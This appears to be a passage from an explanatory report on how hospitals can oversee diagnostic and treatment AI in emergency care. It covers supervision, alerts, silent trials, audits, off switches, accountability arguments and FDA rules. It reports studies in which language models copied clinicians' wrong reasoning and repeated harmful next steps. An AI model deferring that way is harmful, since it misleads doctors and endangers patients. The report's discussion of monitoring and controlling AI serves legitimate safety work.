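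This makes agreement between them less informative. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong diagnosis a quarter of the time. They will agree on the right diagnosis in 64% of cases and on a wrong one in 1%, so a shared diagnosis is about 98% likely to be right. If the AI instead copies the doctor in half of all cases, they will agree on the right diagnosis in 72% of cases and on a wrong one in 10.5%. A shared diagnosis is then only 87% likely to be right, although the doctor will probably feel just as reassured.

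Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases. When the models received a clinician's reasoning that left out the right diagnosis, they were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it than when they worked alone. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was essentially unaffected. The models also repeated harmful next steps from the clinician's input. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that expert raters thought could cause death, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

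When the researchers told three models that the clinician was uncertain, the models regained the accuracy they had lost. A simpler safeguard would be for the software to run the model on the record alone and hide its answer until the doctor has committed to their own. This should work well at triage but less well later, when the record contains the doctor's reasoning.

The trial had no rule for escalation. A department could require doctors to call the consultant whenever the AI lists a dangerous condition that the doctor hasn't considered and no test has ruled out. This seems sensible, but it is only a proposal.

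### The AI alerts the doctor only when it finds a problem

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both an assistant that clinicians had to open and one that runs automatically. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an early version that clinicians opened with a button in the patient record. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background at set points, such as when a clinician records the main complaint or examination. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a green light means no action is needed, a yellow light means there is advice, and a red light means the clinician must review the message before continuing. An automatic assistant doesn't depend on a tired doctor remembering to open it, which matters because doctors used SHAKED less as their shifts went on.

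*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without the AI assistant. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this could be due to chance. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the alerts apparently took little time.

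An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The panel hadn't met the patients, so some of these responses may have been reasonable. Still, clinicians didn't always act on the warnings they were forced to read.

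In an emergency department, most alerts would probably be false even if the system were fairly good. Suppose doctors miss a dangerous condition in four of 400 patients, and the AI detects three of the four but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other patients. Staff would get about 23 alerts, three of them correct. At two minutes each, checking them would take 46 minutes, or about 15 minutes for each missed condition caught. That is a good use of time if doctors still take an alert seriously after 19 false alarms. If they dismiss it, the system has failed even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

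The fourth patient in this example gets no alert, and a busy doctor could mistake that for an all-clear. An alert also depends on what staff have typed, so it may come too late if they write their notes after the patient has left. In Penda's system, the clinician who receives a red alert also resolves it. An emergency department could send unresolved red alerts to the consultant, but this would cause more interruptions.

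### A doctor approves each output before release

Google's g-AMIE, a version of its medical chatbot AMIE, interviews patients but leaves individual advice to a doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how one AI component asks the questions while another checks each of its replies and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or treatment advice. After the interview, the system drafts a medical note and a message to the patient.

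The supervising doctor sees the conversation, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and message, then send the message or, if the information isn't good enough, arrange a follow-up consultation. In the study, experienced primary care doctors reviewed text interviews with actors and approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of 60 cases.

Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, although a text consultation is a slow way to take a history. In interviews, the doctors said the reviews took considerable effort, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

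The supervising doctors' edits didn't reliably help. Independent raters thought the edits improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The doctors did consistently correct invented details, and some of their edits added safety advice that the ratings may not have captured. But a doctor's approval doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the paediatric discharge trial, clinicians also approved drafts while leaving most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in place.

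Approval also creates a queue. If outputs arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and one doctor can check *μ* an hour, a standard formula gives the average wait before checking begins, in hours, as

*λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)).

The formula assumes that checking times vary a lot. Suppose a consultant takes five minutes per output on average, so *μ* is 12. With eight outputs an hour, the average wait is 10 minutes. With 11 an hour, it is 55 minutes, although the department is only 38% busier. Checking 11 outputs an hour also leaves the consultant almost no time for anything else, so they will probably start approving outputs without reading them properly.

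A department could require approval only for outputs that lead directly to treatment or discharge, and review suspected emergencies first because those patients can't wait an hour for someone to find an omission. Doctors in the g-AMIE study wanted more flexible ways to escalate care and contact the patient. In one case, the AI's note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care.

### A supervisor watches live and can stop the conversation

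*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess. The patients had booked urgent appointments, but staff had already determined that none needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer.

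Each patient typed to AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript and summary. A physician watched the whole conversation through screen sharing on a video call, with the camera off, then spoke to the patient to correct any errors. The supervisor had to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

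- there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 completed conversations with AMIE, but they spoke up three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. In an emergency department, the first two interventions would probably have been the most important moments in all 100 conversations, but a count of safety stops does not include them.

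For the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, the researchers reviewed the records eight weeks after the visit to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it first for 56%, among the first three for 75%, and in a list of up to seven for 90%. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining patients and reading AMIE's summary.

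It is encouraging that supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but with a sample this small the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The result also does not show that a supervisor would step in at the right moment, because no conversation required it. A hospital could test this by having actors describe, for example, symptoms of a torn aorta halfway through an ordinary conversation.

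Live supervision takes at least as much of a doctor's time as the conversation, so it can't relieve a shortage of doctors. It makes sense for early trials, which is what the researchers intended it for. In a crowded department, the supervisor would probably get called away or have to watch several conversations at once, and the study didn't test either situation. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at Alan, a French health company, where a doctor has 15 minutes to rate each reply from the chatbot and can take over. That delay may be fine for a question about a rash but is too long for new chest pain.

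### Testing the tool before anyone relies on it

A doctor on shift sees one output at a time, so they can't tell whether the system misses one torn aorta in ten or half of them. Somebody else has to check the system across many patients, ideally starting before staff use it.

In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients' records, but nobody treating them sees its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened. This tests the model on the hospital's real, incomplete data without exposing patients to bad advice. The test of AMIE's treatment plans was similar, because the system stored them for the raters and did not show them to patients or doctors.

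A silent trial can take years to include enough patients with a rare condition. At the rate in the UK chest pain cohort, a trial would need about 28,500 chest pain patients to include 30 with a torn aorta. Chest pain patients made up 5.3% of attendances, so a department with 100,000 attendances a year would need more than five years. Several hospitals could pool their results, or researchers could add old records of rare cases. A silent trial also can't show how doctors respond to the advice, so a small live study is needed to test that.

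*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, the guideline that the SHAKED evaluation followed. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would apply to most studies. It covers whether the system appears useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how people use it, and what a larger trial would need. Under one item, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers describe the intended users and where the system fits into care.

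DECIDE-AI compares early clinical evaluation to early drug trials, which look for harm before larger trials test whether the drug works. But it sets no minimum for accuracy or safety. A study could follow every item and accurately describe a dangerous system, so a hospital shouldn't treat compliance as proof of safety. A separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers reports of later trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it includes the analysis of errors and the skills that users need.

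### Auditing it once it is in use

A hospital should store the AI's original output, because an edited note doesn't show what the doctor changed. Vedadi and colleagues needed both versions to discover that edits often made diagnoses worse. The hospital would also need to record the text the model received, the model's version, and when the doctor saw the output.

Reviewing a random sample can reveal errors that nobody reported. Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases during early use of its assistant. Its later review of 1,000 red alerts was larger, but it couldn't reveal dangerous cases in which the assistant should have raised a red alert and didn't. The sample therefore has to include patients for whom the AI raised no concern.

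The hospital should decide in advance what review result would make it act. Suppose reviewers check 50 randomly chosen outputs a week, and 2% of outputs normally contain a serious error. If the hospital pauses the system whenever reviewers find four or more serious errors in a week, it would pause about once a year by chance, even with no change in the error rate. If the error rate rose to 10%, the chance of a pause in the first week would be about 75%. At five minutes per output, the checks would take about four hours of reviewer time a week. They would detect a general decline fairly quickly, but could easily miss a fault that affected only patients with a rare condition, such as a torn aorta.

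Reviewers can find more serious errors by looking at patients who return or deteriorate. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) used two such triggers at nine hospitals around Boston: a return within 72 hours that led to admission, and a move from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. Pairs of emergency physicians reviewed 288 of these visits and found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 39 (11.0% of the returns and 18.6% of the moves to intensive care).

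The study also reversed the usual roles by having six language models screen the same records for doctors' mistakes. Among returning patients, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 18 of the 21 missed opportunities but raised false alarms for 44% of the other patients. GPT-5 mini flagged nine and raised false alarms for 17%.

Physicians took a median of five minutes per record, so reading all 288 would take one physician 24 hours. Selecting records with the best model for each group of patients would have reduced the reading time to 12.2 hours while still including at least 80% of the missed opportunities. This result is probably optimistic, because Marks and colleagues chose the models and cut-offs using the same patients. They recommend using models to select records for physicians to read, not to decide whether an error occurred, and call for silent trials before routine use.

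GPT-5 mini had the highest agreement with the physicians but was not the best at finding errors. It found only one of the 18 missed opportunities among patients who moved to intensive care. Most records contained no missed opportunity, so a model that nearly always answered "no" would usually agree with the physicians. The physicians agreed with each other on only 82% of cases, so some of the models' apparent errors may be matters of judgement.

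The same triggers could help a hospital check its diagnostic AI. If the woman with chest pain came back two days later with a torn aorta, reviewers could look up what the AI had suggested, when the doctor saw it and what the doctor did next. None of these studies tested whether such reviews prevent later harm. The reviews would also miss patients who went to a hospital outside the network or died at home.

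### Updates and the off switch

An update can change how a system behaves even if the new model is better overall. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 10 of the 18 missed opportunities among patients who moved to intensive care, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 flagged four. The newer model raised fewer false alarms, and its probability estimates separated cases with and without missed opportunities about as well as the older model's. It apparently had a higher threshold for answering "yes". A hospital that installed it without checking could have lost more than half of its correct warnings.

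Changing a setting can have a similar effect. In Lopez and colleagues' study, misleading input from a clinician lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points with reasoning switched off, but by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. A supplier might reduce reasoning to save money or time without the doctors noticing. In the AMIE clinic study, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had to change models after 50 patients because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but their main results combine patients from before and after the change.

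A hospital can keep a fixed set of old cases, including many dangerous ones, and rerun it after every change to the model, its instructions or its settings. This is quick and inexpensive, so skipping it would be hard to justify. The set also needs new cases occasionally, because a supplier could otherwise tune the system to the old ones.

Someone on shift also needs the authority to switch the system off. In the AMIE study, a supervisor could end a single conversation, and the researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to check that supervision was working. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error gave the assistant to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it, until staff noticed and corrected the error. These examples show that study teams can pause and correct a system, but nobody tested whether a busy department would do so in time.

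The consultant in charge should be able to turn the system off at any hour without calling the supplier, and staff should know how to continue without it. A hospital could rehearse this by switching the system off for a planned shift with extra staff, which would also show how much the doctors depend on it.

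## Why should a person answer for treatment and monitoring?

A consultant who can switch off an AI system has some control over it, but somebody still has to answer for what happens to the patient. That could be a doctor who makes every decision, a person who watches and can step in, or only a hospital or company that must explain and pay when something goes wrong. People who want to keep humans accountable often don't say which of these they mean, and their arguments support different ones.

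### Choosing which risks a patient accepts

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Boston experiment, made the case for doctors in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes the main passages. Parsons and Rodman welcome AI's growing accuracy at diagnosis, and their argument doesn't depend on its making mistakes. It has four steps:

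1. Managing a patient means choosing which risks that patient should accept, so there is no single correct answer.
2. Good care often departs from the standard answer. Guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, and a real patient may have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals.
3. Someone must answer for that departure.
4. An AI system can't, because it has nothing to lose, so a clinician must.

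They add that a clinician owns a decision only if he or she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome.

Suppose the doctor suspects that the woman with chest pain has a clot in her lung. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, but she had a bleeding ulcer last month, so the doctor withholds it until the scan. If she dies of the clot, her family can ask the doctor why she didn't get the drug, and the doctor can't answer that the guideline recommended waiting.

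The first step is right, since the same probability of a clot can justify treating one patient and not another. But the patient bears the risk, so this step supports letting her decide at least as much as letting the doctor decide. The second step doesn't distinguish doctors from AI, because a model given information about the ulcer can also depart from the guideline.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its last step, which rests partly on Parsons and Rodman's psychological claim that people who will have to answer for a result weigh the options differently. They probably do, but this doesn't always help the patient. A doctor who fears blame may order needless tests, as the doctors in Wu and colleagues' simulation apparently did. Parsons and Rodman also point out that a clinician who expects to see the patient again will try to preserve the relationship. Emergency doctors usually don't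 expect to see the patient again, so this reason is stronger in general practice.

A doctor who signs 40 AI-written plans at the end of a shift does not meet their demanding condition about reasoning, and so is not accountable in their sense. The argument supports having a doctor decide each case only where the choice between risks is serious. Nobody needs to explore this woman's values before giving her paracetamol, and hospitals already let nurses give some drugs under standing instructions.

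### Consent and trust

A patient can agree to a treatment only if someone has explained its risks and the alternatives, and if she can ask questions and refuse. It is less clear that a human must do the explaining. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites a review of 15 studies of text conversations, and in 13 of them patients reported more empathy from chatbots than from clinicians. Doctors may do better face to face, but this result makes it hard to claim that only a person can explain a treatment well.

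*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) raises the question of why doctors should ask permission to use AI when they don't ask permission to use one scalpel instead of another. One answer is that a scalpel doesn't influence the decision to operate. If an AI's recommendation largely determines a patient's treatment, the patient has good reason to want to know, and perhaps to ask for a person instead.

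Many patients are also uneasy about AI. In a survey cited in an American College of Physicians ethics paper, nearly 60% of Americans worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians, according to epocrates. The survey didn't measure whether AI actually harms those relationships, and people may get used to it as they have to other technology.

When a patient can talk, these arguments support a right to reach a person more strongly than they support having a doctor decide every case. They are stronger when the patient is unconscious or confused, because nobody can ask her how she would weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a clot. Somebody has to judge on her behalf, and most people would probably want that to be a person who can talk to her family.

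### When the patient's condition changes

Treatment creates duties that last for hours. Whoever starts a blood thinner has to check for bleeding, act on the scan result and hand the patient over properly when the shift ends. An AI system that recommended the drug has no duty to follow up.

An alert achieves nothing unless someone is obliged to act on it, even though software can watch without a break while shift changes and waits for a bed constantly interrupt a doctor's attention. Clinicians raised this problem in interviews for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, which concerns software that flags patients at risk of suicide, not emergency care. One asked who would be liable if a flag appeared while the clinician was off sick and the patient then died. Another thought that being the only person with access to the flags would be "a major liability",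 but that a team could share the duty to follow up.

This argument supports having a named person who can respond at any hour, but not requiring that person to approve every measurement or risk estimate.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The operator answers for an ordinary machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. But a machine that learns can change its own rules during use, so neither can predict what it will do. If it harms someone, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

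One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. A healthy person wrongly told they have cancer may suffer badly, but the designers made a sensible choice and had openly stated the program's limits.

Matthias rejects the idea of closing the gap by having a doctor confirm every answer, because the program was meant for places with no experienced pathologist. He argues that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. That goes too far for an emergency department, where a second opinion can be useful even with a consultant present. But he is right that adding a doctor doesn't by itself give anyone control. A doctor who can't tell why a model wrote "strained muscle", and has no time to find out, has hardly more control over the answer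 than the programmer.

The gap is also narrower for a hospital's language model than for the machines Matthias had in mind. The model usually stays the same between updates, so the hospital can measure how often it goes wrong. A hospital that knowingly installs a system that misses one torn aorta in ten has chosen that risk and can fairly answer for it, even if nobody could have predicted the mistake about a particular patient.

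A hospital can also owe a family an explanation and compensation when no individual was at fault. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance. The responsibility gap is therefore a good reason to hold an institution accountable, but it does little to justify requiring a doctor's signature.

### If the AI decides better than the doctor

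All of these arguments would look much weaker if leaving decisions to people led to more deaths. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predict that AI alone will probably give better care than doctors or doctors with AI, at least for thinking tasks such as diagnosing patients and choosing treatment. They argue that once AI is consistently better than people, a person who is there to correct its errors will tend to add more.

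Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Its most relevant example for treatment is a type 2 diabetes trial in which patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The essay also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts.

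Suppose an AI recommends an urgent treatment for 1,000 patients, of whom 950 need it. Doctors veto 10% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. Withholding the treatment kills 5% of the patients who need it, and giving it kills 1% of those who don't. On average, the vetoes prevent 0.3 deaths by sparing 30 patients a needless treatment, but cause almost five by denying 95 patients a treatment they need. Doctors can therefore do more harm than good with their vetoes even when they are six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one.

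A doctor's veto is easiest to defend when the treatment itself is dangerous. If needless treatment killed 20% of patients instead of 1%, the same vetoes would save six lives and lead to about five deaths.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, and Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. But the four are open about the limits of their evidence, most of which comes from simulated cases. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that many of the studies measure steps in care, such as gathering information or following guidelines, and that improving these steps doesn't always make patients healthier. His example is the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, in which the AI improved clinicians' documented plans without a clear effect on treatment failure. That trial tested an AI assisting clinicians,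 not one working alone, so it is only indirect evidence against the prediction.

According to Medical Economics, the essay also cites chess, where by 2017 the best programs had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers. But treatment, unlike chess, often has no agreed definition of success. If the woman refuses a blood thinner because she dreads another bleed, a study that marked decisions against a guideline would count her refusal as an error, even though she hasn't made the AI perform worse. The objection is much stronger for estimates, such as the probability of a clot, than for the choice between risks.

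If good trials showed that emergency patients were more likely to survive, and no less satisfied with their care, when doctors couldn't overrule the AI, then requiring a doctor's decision would mean accepting additional deaths so that a person could answer for them. That would be very hard to defend. Trials haven't shown this yet, but hospitals should be willing to run them.

### Blame without control

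A second objection is that making doctors accountable may protect everyone except the patient and the doctor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because that person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The press initially blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had ignored earlier filter problems, and the designers had given the operators misleading instruments.

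Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to medicine. Just as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, the doctor absorbs legal liability for an AI's recommendation without understanding or controlling how the system reached it. They compare this with Tesla collisions in which the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares in the paper that he is himself "a potential liability sink".)

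Being responsible for the outcome can affect a doctor's decisions as well as who is blamed. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a hypothetical specialist who judges a thyroid cyst harmless while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right. The doctor therefore has a personal reason to go along with the AI even when it is probably wrong, which defeats the purpose of oversight.

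Lawton and colleagues would change what the AI shows rather than excuse doctors from answering for their decisions. The AI could predict the results of each option instead of giving a single recommendation to accept or reject. For the woman with the ulcer, the screen might show her risks of dying from a clot and of having a serious bleed, with and without the blood thinner. She and the doctor could then discuss these risks. The doctor would have a real decision to make, which Parsons and Rodman also require.

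The crumple zone argument is a strong objection to supervision in name only, but not to accountability itself. It suggests that a fair test for any incident is whether the doctor had enough information, time and authority to act differently.

### Could the hospital or the maker answer instead?

Hospitals choose the software, set the staffing and can count the software's errors across thousands of patients. Makers design it and decide when to update it. Both hospitals and makers can do more than any doctor on shift to make it safer, so it seems fair that they should answer for it.

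*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, an ethics paper, argues that it matters who is liable even if the patient is compensated either way. A doctor's employer usually pays, but the paper says a lawsuit still harms the doctor professionally and personally. It adds that a company that is never liable has little reason to make its product better than it needs to be to sell. Some companies have knowingly sold faulty products because paying for the resulting lawsuits was cheaper. Professional regulators can also stop a bad doctor from practising, but software makers face nothing comparable.

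These points favour holding makers and hospitals accountable as well as doctors, not instead of them. A hospital can explain why it bought a system and pay when that system fails, but it can't decide whether a particular patient should have a blood thinner. It could write a rule for such cases, but the rule would need exceptions, and somebody would have to recognise them.

### Where no consultant is available

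The comparison between an AI and a careful consultant assumes that the patient would otherwise see one. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) summarises a proposal by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel to license AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each one. Their main reason is the shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, Bergman describes rural clinics that have lost most or all of their physicians, whose patients wait weeks or drive for hours. He argues that helping the remaining doctors work faster can't close the gap because there are too few of them.

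Under the proposal, an AI would first have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on the US medical licensing exams. It would then complete a period of supervised work, like a newly qualified doctor, before receiving a time-limited licence for particular tasks. Bergman gives the example of a licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The AI would hand over anything that looked serious.

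This is a strong argument, and it applies to emergency departments too. In RCEM's audit, about half of higher-risk adults did not get the required senior review. If a consultant had to approve every AI suggestion, these patients might get neither a consultant's review nor the AI's suggestion.

Handing over serious cases works only if someone can receive them, and a large share of emergency patients might have something serious. A small hospital could use a consultant at another site, who can talk to the patient by video and give instructions to the nurse. This is not as good as having a consultant at the bedside, but a person can still intervene. For a small hospital, that is a more realistic standard than having a doctor decide every case.

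### Dividing the work

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, propose giving doctors and AI separate jobs. In a *New York Times* essay excerpted in gutsandgrowth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they argued that giving doctors AI tools doesn't automatically improve care. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their later editorial on radiology. As Rajpurkar puts it, radiologists are afraid to trust AI fully "but too reliant to ignore it". The editorial rejects complete automation as well, and suggests three ways to divide the work:

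- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's background from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, such as clearly normal scans, and radiologists handle others.

Hospitals could vary whether the AI or the doctor goes first. A trauma centre might let AI go first on overnight chest X-rays and have the doctor go first when teaching residents. Some AI systems already handle whole cases. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* mentions IDx-DR, a system with US clearance to assess images without any physician reading them.

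Toma and Yusupov object that automating the easy cases leaves doctors with only the hardest ones, while their skills decline from lack of routine practice. They also expect AI to fail on unusual cases, which are rare in its training data. The second objection is more serious for emergency care, because an unusual case can look easy. If AI handled the "simple" patients without a doctor, they might include someone whose heart attack the triage nurse had recorded as weakness.

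Dividing the work by task avoids much of this problem. An AI could gather every patient's history and estimate their risks, while a doctor examines each patient and makes the serious decisions. But Topol warns that administrators could use the time saved to make doctors see more patients. Doctors would then have no more time to reason about each decision than before.

### A blood thinner and a patient in the corridor

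The treatment decision is whether to give the woman with the recent ulcer a blood thinner before her scan. An AI may well estimate her risks of a clot and of a bleed better than the doctor can. If so, the doctor should change those estimates only for a specific reason, such as a swollen calf that nobody has recorded. But the doctor should decide with the patient whether to give the drug, and answer for that decision, because the drug could cause a serious bleed, the choice depends on which risk she fears more, and she is awake to discuss it. The hospital should answer for the accuracy of the estimates and for giving the doctor a few minutes to think.

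This conclusion depends on the circumstances. If the patient collapses, staff should follow an agreed emergency plan without waiting for a conversation. If the only doctor present is a junior one, phoning a consultant is better than getting a consultant's signature the next morning.

The monitoring decision is whether anyone needs to see her urgently while she waits in the corridor for the scan. A person cannot make this decision in every case. Software that updates the risk for 30 patients every five minutes produces 360 estimates an hour, and checking each for half a minute would take three hours of staff time per hour.

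The software should therefore be able to call a nurse without a doctor's approval. But a low risk score should never cancel a nurse's own call for help, because a false alarm takes a few minutes and a missed bleed could kill the woman. Each alert also needs a named person to respond, and a second person if the first is busy. Once somebody reaches her, a doctor should decide whether to stop the blood thinner, because that is a treatment decision.

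Responsibility would then depend on what each person could have done:

| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The doctor knew about the ulcer and gave the drug without discussing the risk with her | The doctor |
| The AI badly underestimated her risk of bleeding, and nothing in front of the doctor suggested it | The hospital and the maker |
| An alert reached a nurse who was free and ignored it without a reason | The nurse |
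| An alert came while every available nurse was helping with a cardiac arrest | The hospital |
| No alert came because nobody had been assigned to measure her blood pressure | The hospital |

In real cases, responsibility will be harder to assign. A nurse who ignores an alert after 19 false alarms that night has made a mistake, but the people who set the alarm threshold are partly responsible for it.

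## What do regulators, courts and professional bodies require?

The law divides responsibility somewhat differently from that table. Medical device regulators deal mainly with manufacturers. Courts usually become involved only after a patient has been harmed, and a professional regulator can discipline a doctor whether or not the patient sues. Most of the rules they apply weren't written with language models in mind.

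### When advice counts as a medical device in the United States

US law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it. The guidance, last revised on 29 January 2026, isn't legally binding, but it shows makers where the agency intends to enforce the rules. To be exempt, software has to meet four conditions:

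1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors, such as an ECG tracing.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, a single blood result or a written scan report.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

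The fourth condition in effect tests human oversight, and a lot of emergency software will fail it. The FDA does not think software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

Similar programs can therefore be regulated differently. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it will regulate one that predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours. The guidance likewise separates advice on chronic back pain from advice on back pain after an injury.

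For the woman with chest pain, the FDA's examples suggest the following:

| What the software does | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her ECG tracing | Device | It analyses a pattern from a sensor |
| Flags a possible heart attack from the written ECG report and her blood results | Device | It gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
| Alerts a nurse when her hourly pulse and oxygen readings worsen | Device | It analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision |
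| Lists possible diagnoses from her symptoms, vital signs and blood results | Depends on the intended use | A doctor may or may not have time to review the basis |
| Gathers instructions for her discharge papers | Usually exempt | It summarises information for a professional to check |

The list of diagnoses is the hardest to classify, and it is close to what o1 produced in the Boston experiment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are "time critical". A maker could argue that a doctor waiting three hours for a second troponin test has enough time to review a list. The argument is much weaker if the list appears at triage for a patient who may have a torn aorta.

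For exempt software, the FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the product, and show when information about a patient is missing. For example, a note that nobody has recorded the blood pressure in both arms might prompt a doctor to measure it. But a maker could follow all of this advice and the doctor would still not know why a language model wrote "strained muscle".

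The maker of software that counts as a medical device must meet the FDA's requirements, which may include clearance or approval before sale. When software is exempt, the hospital has to rely more on its own testing. The uncorrected errors in the paediatric discharge trial showed that this testing matters even for software that handles paperwork.

The FDA is considering a different approach to generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper proposes grading software partly by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The paper does not change policy. A scale like this would suit emergency care, because regulators could treat software that calls a nurse differently from software that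 starts a drug.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products, which is also part of the case against making doctors "liability sinks". This argument is convincing for a product's overall error rate, but less convincing when a doctor had a raised troponin result on the screen and didn't read it.

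### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

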